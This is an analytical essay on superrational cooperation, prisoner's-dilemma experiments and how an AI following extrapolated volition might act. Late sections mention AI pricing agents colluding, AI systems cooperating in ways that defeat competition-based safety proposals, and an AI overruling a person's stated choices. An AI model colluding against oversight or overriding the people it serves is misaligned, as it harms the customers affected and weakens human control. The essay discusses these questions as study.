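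Researchers disagree about which feature of the payoffs most affects cooperation. Mengel's *Risk and Temptation* (2018) combined 96 studies with more than 3,500 participants and found that the best predictor in one-shot games was risk, meaning how much you lose by cooperating with a defector. Gächter and colleagues analyzed the 73 games in Mengel's data that people had played once or against changing strangers. Risk no longer had a clear effect when they kept only the 36 true prisoner's dilemmas in which mutual cooperation gave the highest combined payoff. A real effect could have been hard to detect in so few games, but risk had no clear effect in their own experiments either, whereas a larger gain from mutual cooperation consistently led more people to cooperate.

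People cooperate much more when they can talk to each other. Daniel Balliet's meta-analysis, *Communication and Cooperation in Social Dilemmas* (2009), covers 45 comparisons and estimates that communication raises cooperation by about one standard deviation. *Institutions and Cooperation* (Jin, Spadaro and Balliet, 2024) draws on six decades of research with 229,528 participants, including repeated games and games for larger groups. Communication, rewards and punishments raised cooperation more than almost anything else it examined. A selfish causal reasoner would ignore a promise that nobody could enforce. Superrational players could use a conversation to find out whether they reasoned alike, but the effect could also come from people keeping their word.

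Jin and colleagues found no association between cooperation and payment. Most experiments involve small sums, however, so people might behave differently when the stakes are large. Martijn van den Assem, Dennie van Dolder and Richard Thaler tested this in 2012 with the British game show *Golden Balls*. At the end of each episode, two contestants secretly choose whether to split or steal a prize. If both split, each gets half. If only one steals, that contestant gets everything, and if both steal, neither gets anything. The prizes averaged more than $20,000, and 53 percent of the 574 contestants chose to split.

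This is close to the rate at which online workers cooperated for a few dollars. The show's game is not a strict prisoner's dilemma, because stealing gains you nothing if the other contestant steals too. The contestants also talked to each other first and chose in front of a television audience. The result is good evidence that large prizes don't eliminate cooperation, but weaker evidence about how anonymous strangers behave.

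### When people know the other player's move

Shafir and Tversky's *Thinking through uncertainty* (1992) describes players who defected when they knew the other player's move, whether the other had defected or cooperated, but cooperated when they didn't know it. Busemeyer, Asano and Lu's *Explaining interference effects in prisoner dilemma games* (2024) gives the cooperation rates from that study and from a 2006 replication by Busemeyer and Matthews.

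| What the player knew about the other's move | Cooperation, Shafir and Tversky | Cooperation, replication |
|---|---|---|
| The other defected | 3% | 9% |
| The other cooperated | 16% | 16% |
| Nothing | 37% | 34% |

The bottom row is surprising because the other player must either defect or cooperate. If people who didn't know the other player's choice guessed it and then acted as they would if they knew, between 3 and 16 percent of them would cooperate. Shafir and Tversky found that 25 percent of participants defected whichever choice they knew the other player had made, but cooperated when they didn't know.

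This violates the statistician Leonard Savage's sure-thing principle, which says that if you would choose an act after learning that something is true, and also after learning that it is false, you should choose it when you don't know which. Dominance reasoning applies this principle to the other player's move.

A selfish player who follows EDT could behave this way without being confused, because their own choice can be evidence about the other player's choice only until they learn what the other player chose. Oesterheld's example of the postal worker illustrates this.

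Shafir and Tversky explained the behavior differently. It is easy to see that defecting is better for you when you know the other player's move, but when you don't, you have to consider two cases, and many people work through neither. They may then think about what would be best for both players together, which makes cooperating look attractive.

Two later experiments support this explanation. Rachel Croson asked some players to predict the other player's move before choosing their own. Cooperation was 77.5 percent among those who only chose and 55 percent among those who predicted first. With different payoffs, the rates were 62.5 and 42.5 percent. Jan Tesar changed only the order of the questions and found a similar difference. People cooperated 65 percent of the time if they chose first and 42 percent if they predicted first.

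In a different game, thinking about the other player made people more generous rather than less. In an experiment by Mariana Blanco and colleagues, the second player saw the first player's move before responding. Both got 10 if the first player defected. If she cooperated, she got 14 if the second player also cooperated and 7 if he defected. Among first movers, 28 percent cooperated when nobody asked for a prediction, and 55 percent did when they had to predict how the second movers would respond. On average, they predicted that 51 percent of second movers would cooperate, which made cooperating worth about 10.6 to the first mover, compared with 10 for defecting. In both kinds of game, making a prediction moved people toward the act that would earn them more money.

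Shafir and Tversky's other suggestion, quasi-magical thinking, is closer to superrationality, because people act as if their choice could influence the other player's. But the participants had no particular reason to think the other player reasoned as they did. Superrational players also shouldn't care whether the other player has already chosen, as Hofstadter argued with his sealed envelopes. When Michael Morris, Damien Sim and Vittorio Girotto varied the timing in 1998, they found evidence that an illusion of control affected people's choices. People who cooperate for that reason mistakenly treat their choice as if it could influence the other player's, which Hofstadter denied doing.

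Busemeyer and colleagues instead model these results with quantum probability, in which the rate for the unknown case doesn't have to lie between the rates for the two known cases. Such a model can fit the results, but it doesn't show whether people treated their own choice as evidence.

The difference between these explanations matters for extrapolation. Suppose Fred cooperates with strangers only because he never asks himself what he would do in each case. A Fred who "thought faster" would ask, notice that he would defect in both, and probably defect, so his extrapolated self would be less cooperative than he is. But if Fred cooperates because he vaguely feels that his choice is linked to the stranger's, more thought might replace that feeling with the argument from similarity. He would keep cooperating with people who reason as he does, and might stop cooperating with everyone else.

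### Expecting others to choose as you do

People tend to expect others to make the same choice they do, whether that is to cooperate or to defect. In the experiments by Gächter and colleagues, the correlation between choices and expectations ranged from 0.38 to 0.48. Croson found correlations of 0.48 and 0.30.

The psychologists Joachim Krueger and Melissa Acevedo argue that this is partly due to social projection, the use of your own choice or inclination as a guide to other people's. Someone who projects strongly expects to get close to 3 by cooperating and close to 1 by defecting, so cooperating looks better even to a selfish person. Of the explanations for why real people cooperate, this one is the most like superrationality. Like superrational players, projectors don't have to imagine that they influence anyone. But they may expect others to match them without considering whether the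 others reason the same way, and they usually think a match is likely, not certain.

The correlation doesn't show that people project, because they might instead form an expectation first and then cooperate if they think the other player will. Gächter and colleagues favor this explanation, known as conditional cooperation, and cite experiments in which changing people's expectations changed their choices. Tesar's results are mixed. When people made their own choice first, 52 percent predicted cooperation, compared with 39 percent when they predicted first. This is consistent with projection, since most of those who chose first had just cooperated. But the correlation between prediction and choice was weaker when the choice came first, 0.26 compared with 0.36, which is not what we would expect from simple projection.

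How far you should project your own choice onto others depends on what else you know. If you know nothing about how often people cooperate, and every rate from 0 to 100 percent seems equally likely, your own choice is your only evidence. You should then think that a stranger is 2/3 likely to cooperate if you cooperate, and 1/3 likely if you defect. The stranger would match you with probability 2/3, slightly less than the 5/7 you need for cooperating to be the better choice. You would expect 2 from cooperating and about 2.33 from defecting.

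So with the standard payoffs, even complete ignorance about other people doesn't justify cooperating, and knowledge weakens the case further. If you had already seen how a hundred strangers played, your own choice would change your estimate of the chance that the next one cooperates by only about one percentage point. Extrapolated people would know far more about each other's behavior. If they projected their own choices onto others only as much as their evidence justified, they would have less reason to cooperate than some real people think they have. To keep cooperating, they would need evidence that particular people decided in the same way as they did.

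### Kindness, confusion and habit

People may also cooperate for reasons that have nothing to do with similarity, and Gächter and colleagues list several that could explain their results. Many people dislike unequal outcomes, and some will give up money to increase the players' combined payoff. Others enjoy cooperating, think it is right, or see the other player as a teammate. Each of these motives can get stronger as the gain from mutual cooperation grows, so observing the effect of payoffs isn't enough to distinguish between them.

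Reciprocity is another possible reason, but the evidence for it is mixed. Only 16 percent of Shafir and Tversky's participants cooperated when they knew the other player had cooperated. Peter Kvam and colleagues found more reciprocity in games against computer agents with different reputations. When no promises were involved, people cooperated 40 percent of the time with agents known for cooperating and 16 percent of the time with agents known for defecting. Perhaps people learn less about whether someone deserves kindness from a single cooperative move than from a reputation. They also know for certain that they can exploit a player who has already cooperated.

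Some people may simply misunderstand the game. In *Facing the Grim Truth*, Duffy, Hopkins and Kornienko (2026) had people play repeated dilemmas against a robot and told them exactly how it worked. The robot cooperated until the player defected, then defected in every remaining round. A player who had defected could therefore only lose money by cooperating again, and there was no other person to help or treat fairly. In the three groups studied, between 40 and 54 percent of participants made this mistake at least once.

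The same experiment gives a rough idea of how much one-shot cooperation could come from confusion or habit. In some games, there was only a 10 percent chance of a second round, so players should have defected at once, but between 10 and 26 percent cooperated in the first round. Gächter's participants cooperated at least twice as often against people in a game with similar relative payoffs. The two experiments differ in many ways, but the comparison suggests that confusion explains some cooperation and that most of it has other causes.

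Duffy and colleagues also found signs that some people cooperate out of habit. People who described themselves as more patient were more likely to start by cooperating, but only if they scored low on a test of whether people check their first intuitions. Patience pays off in repeated dealings outside the laboratory, and Duffy and colleagues suggest that people who don't fully grasp a game fall back on what works in comparable situations elsewhere. Better understanding would weaken this kind of cooperation, unless people also wanted to keep the habit.

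### Measuring the gap

The table compares real people with two kinds of selfish reasoner in a one-shot dilemma with the standard payoffs. The figures for real people come from experiments whose payoffs were not exactly the same.

| Player | Exact copy | Anonymous stranger | Known defector | Unconditional cooperator |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Real people | Not measured | 38–53% cooperate (measured) | 3–9% cooperate (measured) | 16% cooperate (measured with someone known to have cooperated, which is only similar) |
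| Selfish causal reasoners | Defect (derived) | Defect (derived) | Defect (derived) | Defect (derived) |
| Selfish superrational reasoners | Cooperate (derived) | Defect, unless the chance that the stranger mirrors them is above about 41–43% (derived) | Defect (derived) | Defect (derived) |

The 41 to 43 percent in the bottom row comes from the earlier formula for mirroring, assuming that strangers who aren't mirroring you cooperate as often as Gächter's participants did.

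**How often people cooperate.** If premises 1 to 4 hold, extrapolated people always cooperate with one another, while real people do so about half the time. That is a large difference, but real people are about as far from the causal reasoner as from the superrational one. Random pairs of people who played for the standard payoffs and cooperated at the rates in the table would average between 2.0 and 2.3 each. Causal reasoners would get 1 and superrational reasoners who recognized each other would get 3, so real people get between half and two thirds of the benefit of mutual cooperation.

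"Differs sharply" is therefore too strong a description of people in general. It fits the quarter of students who always defected, whose choice would change completely, but not the 8 percent who always cooperated, whose choice would stay the same.

A selfish superrational reasoner would usually defect against an ordinary stranger, because few strangers decide as she does. About half of real people would cooperate with that stranger. So while extrapolation could make people more cooperative with each other's extrapolated selves, it could also make them less cooperative with the people they actually meet.

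A sharp difference is much more likely in why people cooperate. Real people cooperate out of kindness, fairness, habit, confusion and a vague sense that others will do the same. Only the last of these, known as social projection, resembles the superrational argument, and even people who project seldom start from the premise that others reason as they do. Hofstadter's friends who cooperated gave reasons other than superrationality. However, most experiments record people's choices but not their reasoning, so a small share of people could still reason superrationally.

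The three rows of the table are similar when players know the other's move. Real people nearly always defect against a defector, and five in six defect against a cooperator. A quarter of Shafir and Tversky's participants cooperated only when they didn't know the other's move, which is what superrational players would do if they thought the other player was similar enough to them.

The difference should be clearest when the opponent is an exact copy, since causal reasoners then defect and superrational reasoners cooperate, but nobody can test that case on people. Experimenters could instead vary how similar people believe their opponents' reasoning is to their own, as Kundu and colleagues did with language models. They would have to separate similarity from friendliness, because people may be kinder to those who resemble them. Until we know how people respond to similarity of reasoning alone,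 it is too early to call the difference sharp at this level.

Premise 5 is therefore true in a limited form. Real people cooperate less often than the superrational people in the argument would with one another, and mostly for other reasons, but they do not consistently defect.

### Whether people would recognize the choice as their own

Yudkowsky's term "distance" helps describe how this gap would look to the person whose volition the AI extrapolates. For someone who already cooperates with strangers, cooperation is at distance zero. But if she cooperates out of kindness, she may find her extrapolated self's reasons strange and be dismayed that this self would exploit an unconditional cooperator.

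For someone who defects, the distance to cooperation depends on how they respond to the argument. If they would agree as soon as they heard it, the distance is short. Many of Hofstadter's friends followed his argument and still felt that it was wrong. If learning more would change their minds, the distance is medium rather than long, because they already understand the proposal well enough to reject it. If they would keep rejecting it however much they learned, cooperating for this reason isn't part of their volition.

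Yudkowsky thinks that someone helping a friend, Fred, should not extrapolate beyond what Fred would readily agree to. If Fred has heard the argument and still disagrees, "that settles it", and no one should trust a politician who claims to know Fred's volition better than Fred does. His reason is that people are too bad at extrapolating and too fond of interfering in others' lives for their own good. He doesn't apply the same limit to a very powerful AI, which he thinks needs different precautions. He thinks a genie would not help Fred if it explained why his wish was dangerous and then granted it anyway because he insisted. Fred is not in that kind of danger when he defects in a small game, so there is much less reason to override his stated view.

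Whether the choice is also muddled depends on why people make it. Someone might cooperate when she doesn't know the other player's move, but defect if she learned it, whatever it was. If she cooperates because she hasn't thought through the two cases, she will wish she had defected as soon as she learns the other player's move. This is much like wanting a banana only until you get one, and Yudkowsky would have the AI give such a wish less weight. If she cooperates because her choice is evidence about the other player's, she can consistently be glad she cooperated when she didn't know and say she would have defected if she had known. An AI that saw only her three choices could not tell which reason she had.

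## From what an ideal self would do to what would help a real person

Even if extrapolated people would all cooperate with one another, that wouldn't settle what an AI should do for real people. Premise 6 is that this cooperation affects what the AI should do, and the example that introduced it had the AI copy the move of Fred's extrapolated self. But in Arbital's definition of CEV, the AI does what people would want *the AI* to do if they knew more and thought better. An extrapolated Fred who cooperates with other extrapolated people might want the AI to do something else for the real Fred.

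### The ideal self as an example and as an adviser

Philosophers who define a person's good by what an ideal version of that person would want face the same choice. Railton (1986), in *Moral Realism*, calls the real person A and calls the version with full information and faultless reasoning about means A+. He asks what A+ would want A to seek if A+ were in A's actual situation, rather than what A+ wants for himself. The two can differ because idealizing someone changes them. A+ has all the information already, so he wants no more for himself, but he may well want A to find some.

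In Railton's example, a traveler called Lonnie feels miserable and craves a glass of milk. He can't tell from how he feels that he is dehydrated, and milk would make the dehydration worse. A fully informed Lonnie would want the real Lonnie to drink clear fluids, although the real Lonnie would find them distasteful.

The philosopher Michael Smith gives an example adapted from Gary Watson and retold in *Sound Advice and Internal Reasons* (Tubert, 2016). A squash player has just suffered a humiliating defeat and wants to smash her opponent in the face with her racquet. A fully rational version of her would walk over and shake hands. If the real player copies this ideal self and walks over, she will lose control and hit her opponent. If she asks her ideal self for advice instead, it will tell her to leave the court and calm down. Overton (1996), reviewing Smith's paper, explains that you should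 ask your better self what he would do if he were you, rather than what you would do if you were him.

An adviser has to know which facts about the real person to accept and which to correct. Tubert suggests accepting your abilities, along with any desire that doesn't rest on another desire, such as waking up longing for the beach. The adviser can correct desires that rest on other desires. If you want to take the number 5 bus only because you think it goes to the beach, and it doesn't, the adviser should ignore that desire.

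A player's wish to defect, like the wish to take the bus, usually rests on wanting something, here a high payoff, and on a belief about how to get it. An adviser who thinks the player's reasoning is mistaken can therefore set the wish aside. But the adviser has to accept the facts about the opponent. If the opponent will defect whatever the player does, the player has to plan around that, just as the squash player has to plan around her temper.

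Railton admits that A+ may not be able to set his own desires aside completely when he imagines being in A's place. So an extrapolated person who had come to value superrational cooperation for its own sake might recommend it too often.

### Four ways to help Alice

Alice and Bob are about to play a single prisoner's dilemma with the standard payoffs. Bob follows the dominance argument, and an AI trying to help Alice knows that he will defect. Alice hasn't decided what to do. Her extrapolated self is selfish and superrational, and would cooperate with Bob's extrapolated self.

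Knowing what someone wants doesn't settle how to help them. In the case of Fred and the diamond, Yudkowsky says a helper could advise Fred to ask for box B, open the boxes so he can look, hand him box B, destroy box A with a flamethrower, or quietly move the diamond into box A. The helper could also let Fred make his mistake, so that he learns to choose more carefully. Most of these get Fred the diamond, but they leave him with different amounts of choice. The AI has a similar range of options with Alice.

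| What the AI does | Alice gets | Bob gets | What the AI needs |
|---|---|---|---|
| Advises Alice to cooperate | 0 | 5 | Alice's trust |
| Advises Alice to defect | 1 | 1 | Alice's trust |
| Enforces an agreement to cooperate | 3 | 3 | Consent from both, and the power to hold them to it |
| Fines anyone who defects 2.5 | 3 | 3 | Power over both |

The AI would advise Alice to cooperate if it treated her extrapolated self as an example to follow. As an adviser, that self would tell her to defect, because Bob's choice doesn't depend on hers and so superrationality gives her no reason to cooperate with him. If her extrapolated self gave Bob's payoff a weight above 1/4, it would advise cooperating, but out of kindness.

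Suppose the AI offers Alice and Bob an agreement that makes them both cooperate if they both sign. If either refuses, they play as before and both defect. Bob gets 3 if they both sign and 1 otherwise, so signing can't hurt him and may gain him 2. The same is true for Alice. The agreement works even if they are both selfish, follow CDT and don't think alike.

The agreement is less attractive to Bob if he expects Alice to cooperate without it. Let *p* be the probability that she would cooperate if he refused to sign. Refusing is worth 1 + 4*p* to him, compared with 3 if they both sign, so he should refuse if *p* is above 1/2. An AI with a reputation for telling people to cooperate unconditionally would make such agreements harder to reach.

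**Changed payoffs.** With a fine of 2.5 for defecting, a lone defector gets 2.5 instead of 5, and mutual defectors get −1.5 each instead of 1. Cooperating now gives a higher payoff whatever the other player does, so Bob's own dominance reasoning leads him to cooperate, and nobody pays the fine. The fine has to be more than 2, because with a fine between 1 and 2, defecting against a cooperator would still give a higher payoff and the game would become Chicken. Unlike the agreement, the fine doesn't need Bob's consent, although he too ends up with 3 instead of 1.

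Alice's extrapolated self would prefer the agreement or the fine to either kind of advice, because she would get 3 instead of 1 or 0. She would prefer them even if she followed CDT, so whether she is superrational makes no difference here to what the AI should do. It would make a difference if the AI could only give advice and the real Bob was similar enough to Alice for their choices to be correlated. A superrational adviser would then tell her to cooperate, while one that followed CDT would tell her to defect. Premise 6 is true in some situations, but a third party that can bind both players removes the dilemma without anyone needing to be superrational.

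Conitzer and Oesterheld (2023), in *Foundations of Cooperative AI*, give a more realistic case. Two charitable funds each have $10,000 left to donate. Each values fighting global warming at 2 units per dollar and cleaning its own town's streets at 3 units per dollar, and places no value on cleaning the other town's. If both clean their own streets, each gets 30,000 units of value. If both donate to fight global warming, each gets 40,000. If only one does, it gets 20,000 and the other gets 50,000. This is a prisoner's dilemma, and the funds could solve it if each made a donation to fight global warming that takes effect only if the other does the same.

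Players can also commit to cooperation gradually, even when no one is powerful enough to enforce an agreement. Conitzer's *AI Agents May Cooperate Better If They Don't Resemble Us* describes two programs to which the players take turns adding lines of code. Each line makes the program cooperate with 40 percent probability, and each player can check the other's latest line before adding one. Suppose Alice adds the first line and Bob refuses to continue. With the standard payoffs, he can then expect at most 0.4 × 5 + 0.6 × 1 = 2.6. If they both keep adding lines, each gets close to 3.

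### Dilemmas that outsiders want to keep

Now suppose Alice and Bob own the only two bakeries in town. They cooperate by charging high prices and defect by cutting them. An AI that enforced every agreement both parties would accept would enforce their agreement to keep prices high. Compared with low prices at both bakeries, this agreement leaves each baker 2 units better off. Suppose it also leaves their customers 6 units worse off.

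Conitzer and Oesterheld mention price-setting as a case where we generally want the players to compete, and they warn that AI pricing programs may learn to collude. They add that some proposals for making AI safe rely on competition between AI systems and might fail if those systems cooperated.

The original prisoner story raises the same issue. The prosecutor creates the dilemma on purpose by offering each prisoner freedom for testifying against the other. If both prisoners are guilty of something serious, other people may be glad that each has a reason to talk. If both are innocent, the same offer pushes each to accuse the other falsely, and other people should want them to stay silent. Extrapolated people could therefore want to keep the dilemma for guilty prisoners and protect innocent ones from it.

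Superrationality doesn't necessarily favor the bakers' agreement either. Most people sell one thing and buy many. If every trade fixed its prices, a baker would earn more from bread but pay more for everything else. A baker who asked what would happen if all sellers did the same might prefer competition. Superrational people's decision to cooperate in a small game can depend on whether they are thinking about the two players or about everyone who faces a similar choice.

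An AI that followed CEV would have to count the customers' wishes as well as the bakers'. It might do this through general rules instead of judging each agreement. Yudkowsky suggests that people's extrapolated volition should choose a small set of background rules that everyone can learn, and leave the details of individual lives alone. For example, the AI might enforce voluntary agreements unless they harm other people. That would help Alice and Bob in the original game but not as bakers, because their agreement would harm their customers. Yudkowsky regards such ideas about a good place to live as guesses that programmers shouldn't build in from the start, so extrapolated humanity would decide whether to have this rule.

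### When different people have different AIs

The AI in Yudkowsky's proposal can hold both players to an agreement because it serves everyone and is powerful enough to enforce one. If Alice and Bob each have their own AI, the two AIs can end up in a prisoner's dilemma with each other.

Conitzer and Oesterheld imagine two AI agents that each provide part of a service. Each chooses a quality from 0 to 7, and the whole service is only as good as its worse part. People care only about the quality of the whole. The agents care about it too, but the one that chooses the lower quality also gets a bonus of 4. If they choose the same quality, they split the bonus equally.

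| First agent's quality | Second agent's quality | First agent gets | Second agent gets | Quality people receive |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 7 | 7 | 9 | 9 | 7 |
| 6 | 7 | 10 | 6 | 6 |
| 6 | 6 | 8 | 8 | 6 |
| 5 | 6 | 9 | 5 | 5 |
| 0 | 0 | 2 | 2 | 0 |

If both agents choose 7, either can gain 1 by dropping to 6. The other then does better by going lower, and so on down to 0. The only equilibrium is for both agents to choose 0, which gives them 2 each instead of a possible 9 and gives people a worthless service. Conitzer and Oesterheld say that typical learning algorithms, which consider only the learning agent's own payoff, would end up there too.

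This can happen even if the agents' aims are very close to what people want. When both agents have chosen the same quality, an agent that goes one step lower gains half the bonus and loses one step of quality. In the table, it gains 2 and loses 1. Conitzer's slides use qualities from 0 to 100 in steps of ten and a bonus of 22, so each step down gains 11 and loses 10. The agents could each get 111, but in equilibrium they each get 11. With smaller steps, an even smaller bonus would have the same effect.

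Conitzer and Oesterheld also suggest reading the example as two agents, each perfectly aligned with a different group of people, where the groups' aims conflict slightly. Each AI then serves its own group faithfully, and both groups end up badly off. Similarly, if one AI perfectly followed Alice's extrapolated volition and another perfectly followed Bob's, Alice and Bob could each get 1 instead of 3.

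Here how the AIs reason matters, whether or not the people they serve are superrational. Conitzer and Oesterheld point out that different people may use copies, or near copies, of the same software. The AIs could then be far more alike than the people are, so an AI that followed EDT would have a good reason to cooperate. A designer who followed CDT could also choose to build AIs that reason this way, because that choice would cause all the copies to cooperate. Conitzer and Oesterheld say that research on training such agents has only begun.

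If the AIs can read each other's code, they could instead use a program that Oesterheld proposed in 2019. It cooperates outright 1 percent of the time. Otherwise it simulates the other program and copies its move. When two of these programs meet, each simulation may start another, until eventually one cooperates outright. The others copy that move, so both programs cooperate. Unlike a program that cooperates only with exact copies of itself, this one can cooperate with different code.

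Later work applies the worry about aligned agents to AI systems more generally. *Solipsistic Superintelligence is Unlikely to be Cooperative* (Trivedi, Jaques and colleagues, 2026) argues that a system can be perfectly aligned with its specification and still make things worse when it acts among others that adapt to it. In its hypothetical example, three competing reservation systems make phantom bookings to secure tables for their users. Restaurants respond by overbooking, and hundreds of people can't get a meal in a city full of empty tables.

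That scenario is invented, but Trivedi and colleagues also cite research in which pricing algorithms learned to charge more than competitive prices without explicitly communicating. Cooperation between the pricing algorithms does harm, as does the reservation systems' failure to cooperate. It would therefore be a mistake to tell every AI simply to cooperate with other AIs. Trivedi and colleagues use "cooperation" for the process by which a society settles on good arrangements, which can include competition between individuals.

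### Checking a selfish majority

Extrapolated people might also agree on something terrible. Arbital's worry is that most of them would want to create artificial people and hurt them. Its proposed safeguard has three stages:

1. The AI extrapolates everyone on Earth as if nobody were going to check the result. It then extrapolates the people who contributed to the project, giving more weight to those who contributed more, and lets them vote yes or no. They can't make detailed changes. If they vote yes, the AI acts on the result.
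2. If they vote no, the AI extrapolates everyone again but leaves out any part of a person's decision-making that would ignore other people's wishes and welfare if it had unchecked power. The contributors vote on this fallback too.
3. If they reject the fallback, the AI shuts down safely so that people can decide what to do next.

Arbital describes the fallback as a kind of poetic justice. Someone who thinks it is fine to act without regard for others can't fairly complain when the project leaves that part of them out.

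The people who vote are themselves extrapolated, which avoids the risk that real contributors might look at the result and override a future better than the one they had in mind. Arbital gives the example of ancient Greeks who build such an AI and are horrified that the future it has chosen contains no glorious deaths in battle.

The procedure works as intended only if extrapolated people don't take the vote into account when choosing a plan. Suppose the majority values a world with slaves at 10, a milder plan that contributors would barely tolerate at 8, and the fallback at 2. If they ignore the vote, they choose slavery, the contributors reject it, and the majority gets the fallback, worth 2. If they anticipate the vote, they choose the milder plan and get 8.

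They could do this without meeting the contributors. An extrapolated person is a prediction, and the AI's actions depend on what it predicts the person would choose. Someone who followed FDT or the closely related UDT would see this prediction as depending on their decision procedure. Arbital therefore has the AI delete any worry about being checked.

Arbital says that the check should not influence the extrapolation and the actual future, but it doesn't explain why, and the milder plan may sound like an improvement. One good reason is that contributors would have more influence than a yes-or-no vote is meant to give them if the majority adjusted its plans to suit them. A yes vote would also be less reassuring, since it might only mean that the majority had found the worst plan the contributors would accept.

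The AI also removes strategic thinking from the contributors. If they valued everyone's result at 6 and the fallback at 9, they could vote against a tolerable result to get the fallback. Under Arbital's proposal, they judge only whether the result is too horrible to allow, without comparing it with the fallback.

These deletions could also remove the reasoning that leads to cooperation, depending on how much the AI deletes. If it removes only the worry about the contributors' vote, two extrapolated people who reason alike can still cooperate with each other, because nobody has to check them. If it removes all thought about what depends on one's own decision procedure, FDT players lose their reason to cooperate even with an exact copy. They then compare 3*p* with 1 + 4*p* and defect. Arbital's instructions are of the first, narrower kind, but to follow them an AI would have to separate one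 worry from a general habit of reasoning.

That could be difficult, because some cooperation depends on being checked. The FDT player who cooperated with a rock did so only because other players cared whether she would. PrudentBot and Gauthier's constrained maximizers also cooperate only with players they can examine in some way. If the AI deleted every concern about being examined, it would remove these reasons for cooperating, so it would have to delete the concern about the contributors and keep the concern about other players.

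The fallback creates another difficulty for people who cooperate only because of how they reason. A selfish superrational person cooperates with equals because their choices are linked to hers. If she had unchecked power, that link would no longer matter to her, so she might ignore everyone else. The fallback would then leave out that part of her, though it would still include a kind person. An FDT player might still share power if, before anyone knew who would get it, she would have wanted everyone to commit to sharing. But she would have to reason updatelessly as well as recognize players who think like her.

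### When the real person disagrees

Yudkowsky notes that society makes dangerous exceptions to his rule against overruling a friend who disagrees, such as letting parents overrule their children. An AI might extrapolate much better than a parent does, but being right about what Alice would eventually want doesn't settle how far the AI may go in acting on that knowledge.

The four ways of helping Alice interfere with her choices to different degrees. She can ignore advice, and she can decline to sign an agreement. If she reads the agreement and signs it, the real Alice has agreed, so the AI isn't relying on a distant version of her. A fine applies whether she accepts it or not. The AI would interfere still more if it chose her move for her because her extrapolated self would have chosen it.

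Giving people more of what they seem to want can also be unhelpful. Arbital gives the example of serving pepperoni pizza to a vegetarian because it would taste best to them. Similarly, suppose Alice cooperates because she thinks exploiting people is wrong. If the AI defects on her behalf, she may get more money but lose something she cares about more.

Arbital also considers how to help people whose preferences are muddled, such as someone who prefers onions to pineapple on a pizza, pineapple to mushrooms, and mushrooms to onions. The AI could work out what this person would ask for after learning that their preferences are circular. If the answer depended heavily on how the AI explained this, it could let them choose their own topping and just make sure the pizza wasn't poisonous. Similarly, if someone cooperates in a prisoner's dilemma only when they don't know the other player's move,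 the AI could work out what they would ask for once they noticed this pattern.

The best argument for looking further ahead is that people have been badly wrong about things that seemed normal to them. Yudkowsky mentions slavery, and notes that people only a little older than he is could remember when Black passengers had to ride at the back of the bus. He thinks we may be making similar mistakes now. An AI that acted only on what people currently accept could make those mistakes permanent. He therefore wants the AI to look for what people would later regret, so that "if we predictably scream later, the rules change now."

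Regret gives the AI a reason to offer Alice the agreement, but not to make her cooperate without an agreement. If she cooperates and Bob defects, she will probably wish she had defected. If they both defect, she may wish Bob had cooperated, but she won't regret her own move unless she comes to reason differently. If the AI enforces an agreement and both get 3, neither is likely to regret signing it.

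Yudkowsky's historical examples are also much more serious than Alice's game. Enslaved people and Black bus passengers suffered from other people's decisions, so respecting the choices of the people in charge didn't protect them. If Alice refuses to sign, she and Bob each lose 2, and she can reasonably tell the AI to leave her alone. If the players were two governments deciding whether to give up their nuclear weapons, a refusal could kill millions of people who had no part in the decision. The AI would then have a much stronger reason to act on what those governments' citizens would want on reflection, even if their leaders still disagreed after hearing the argument.
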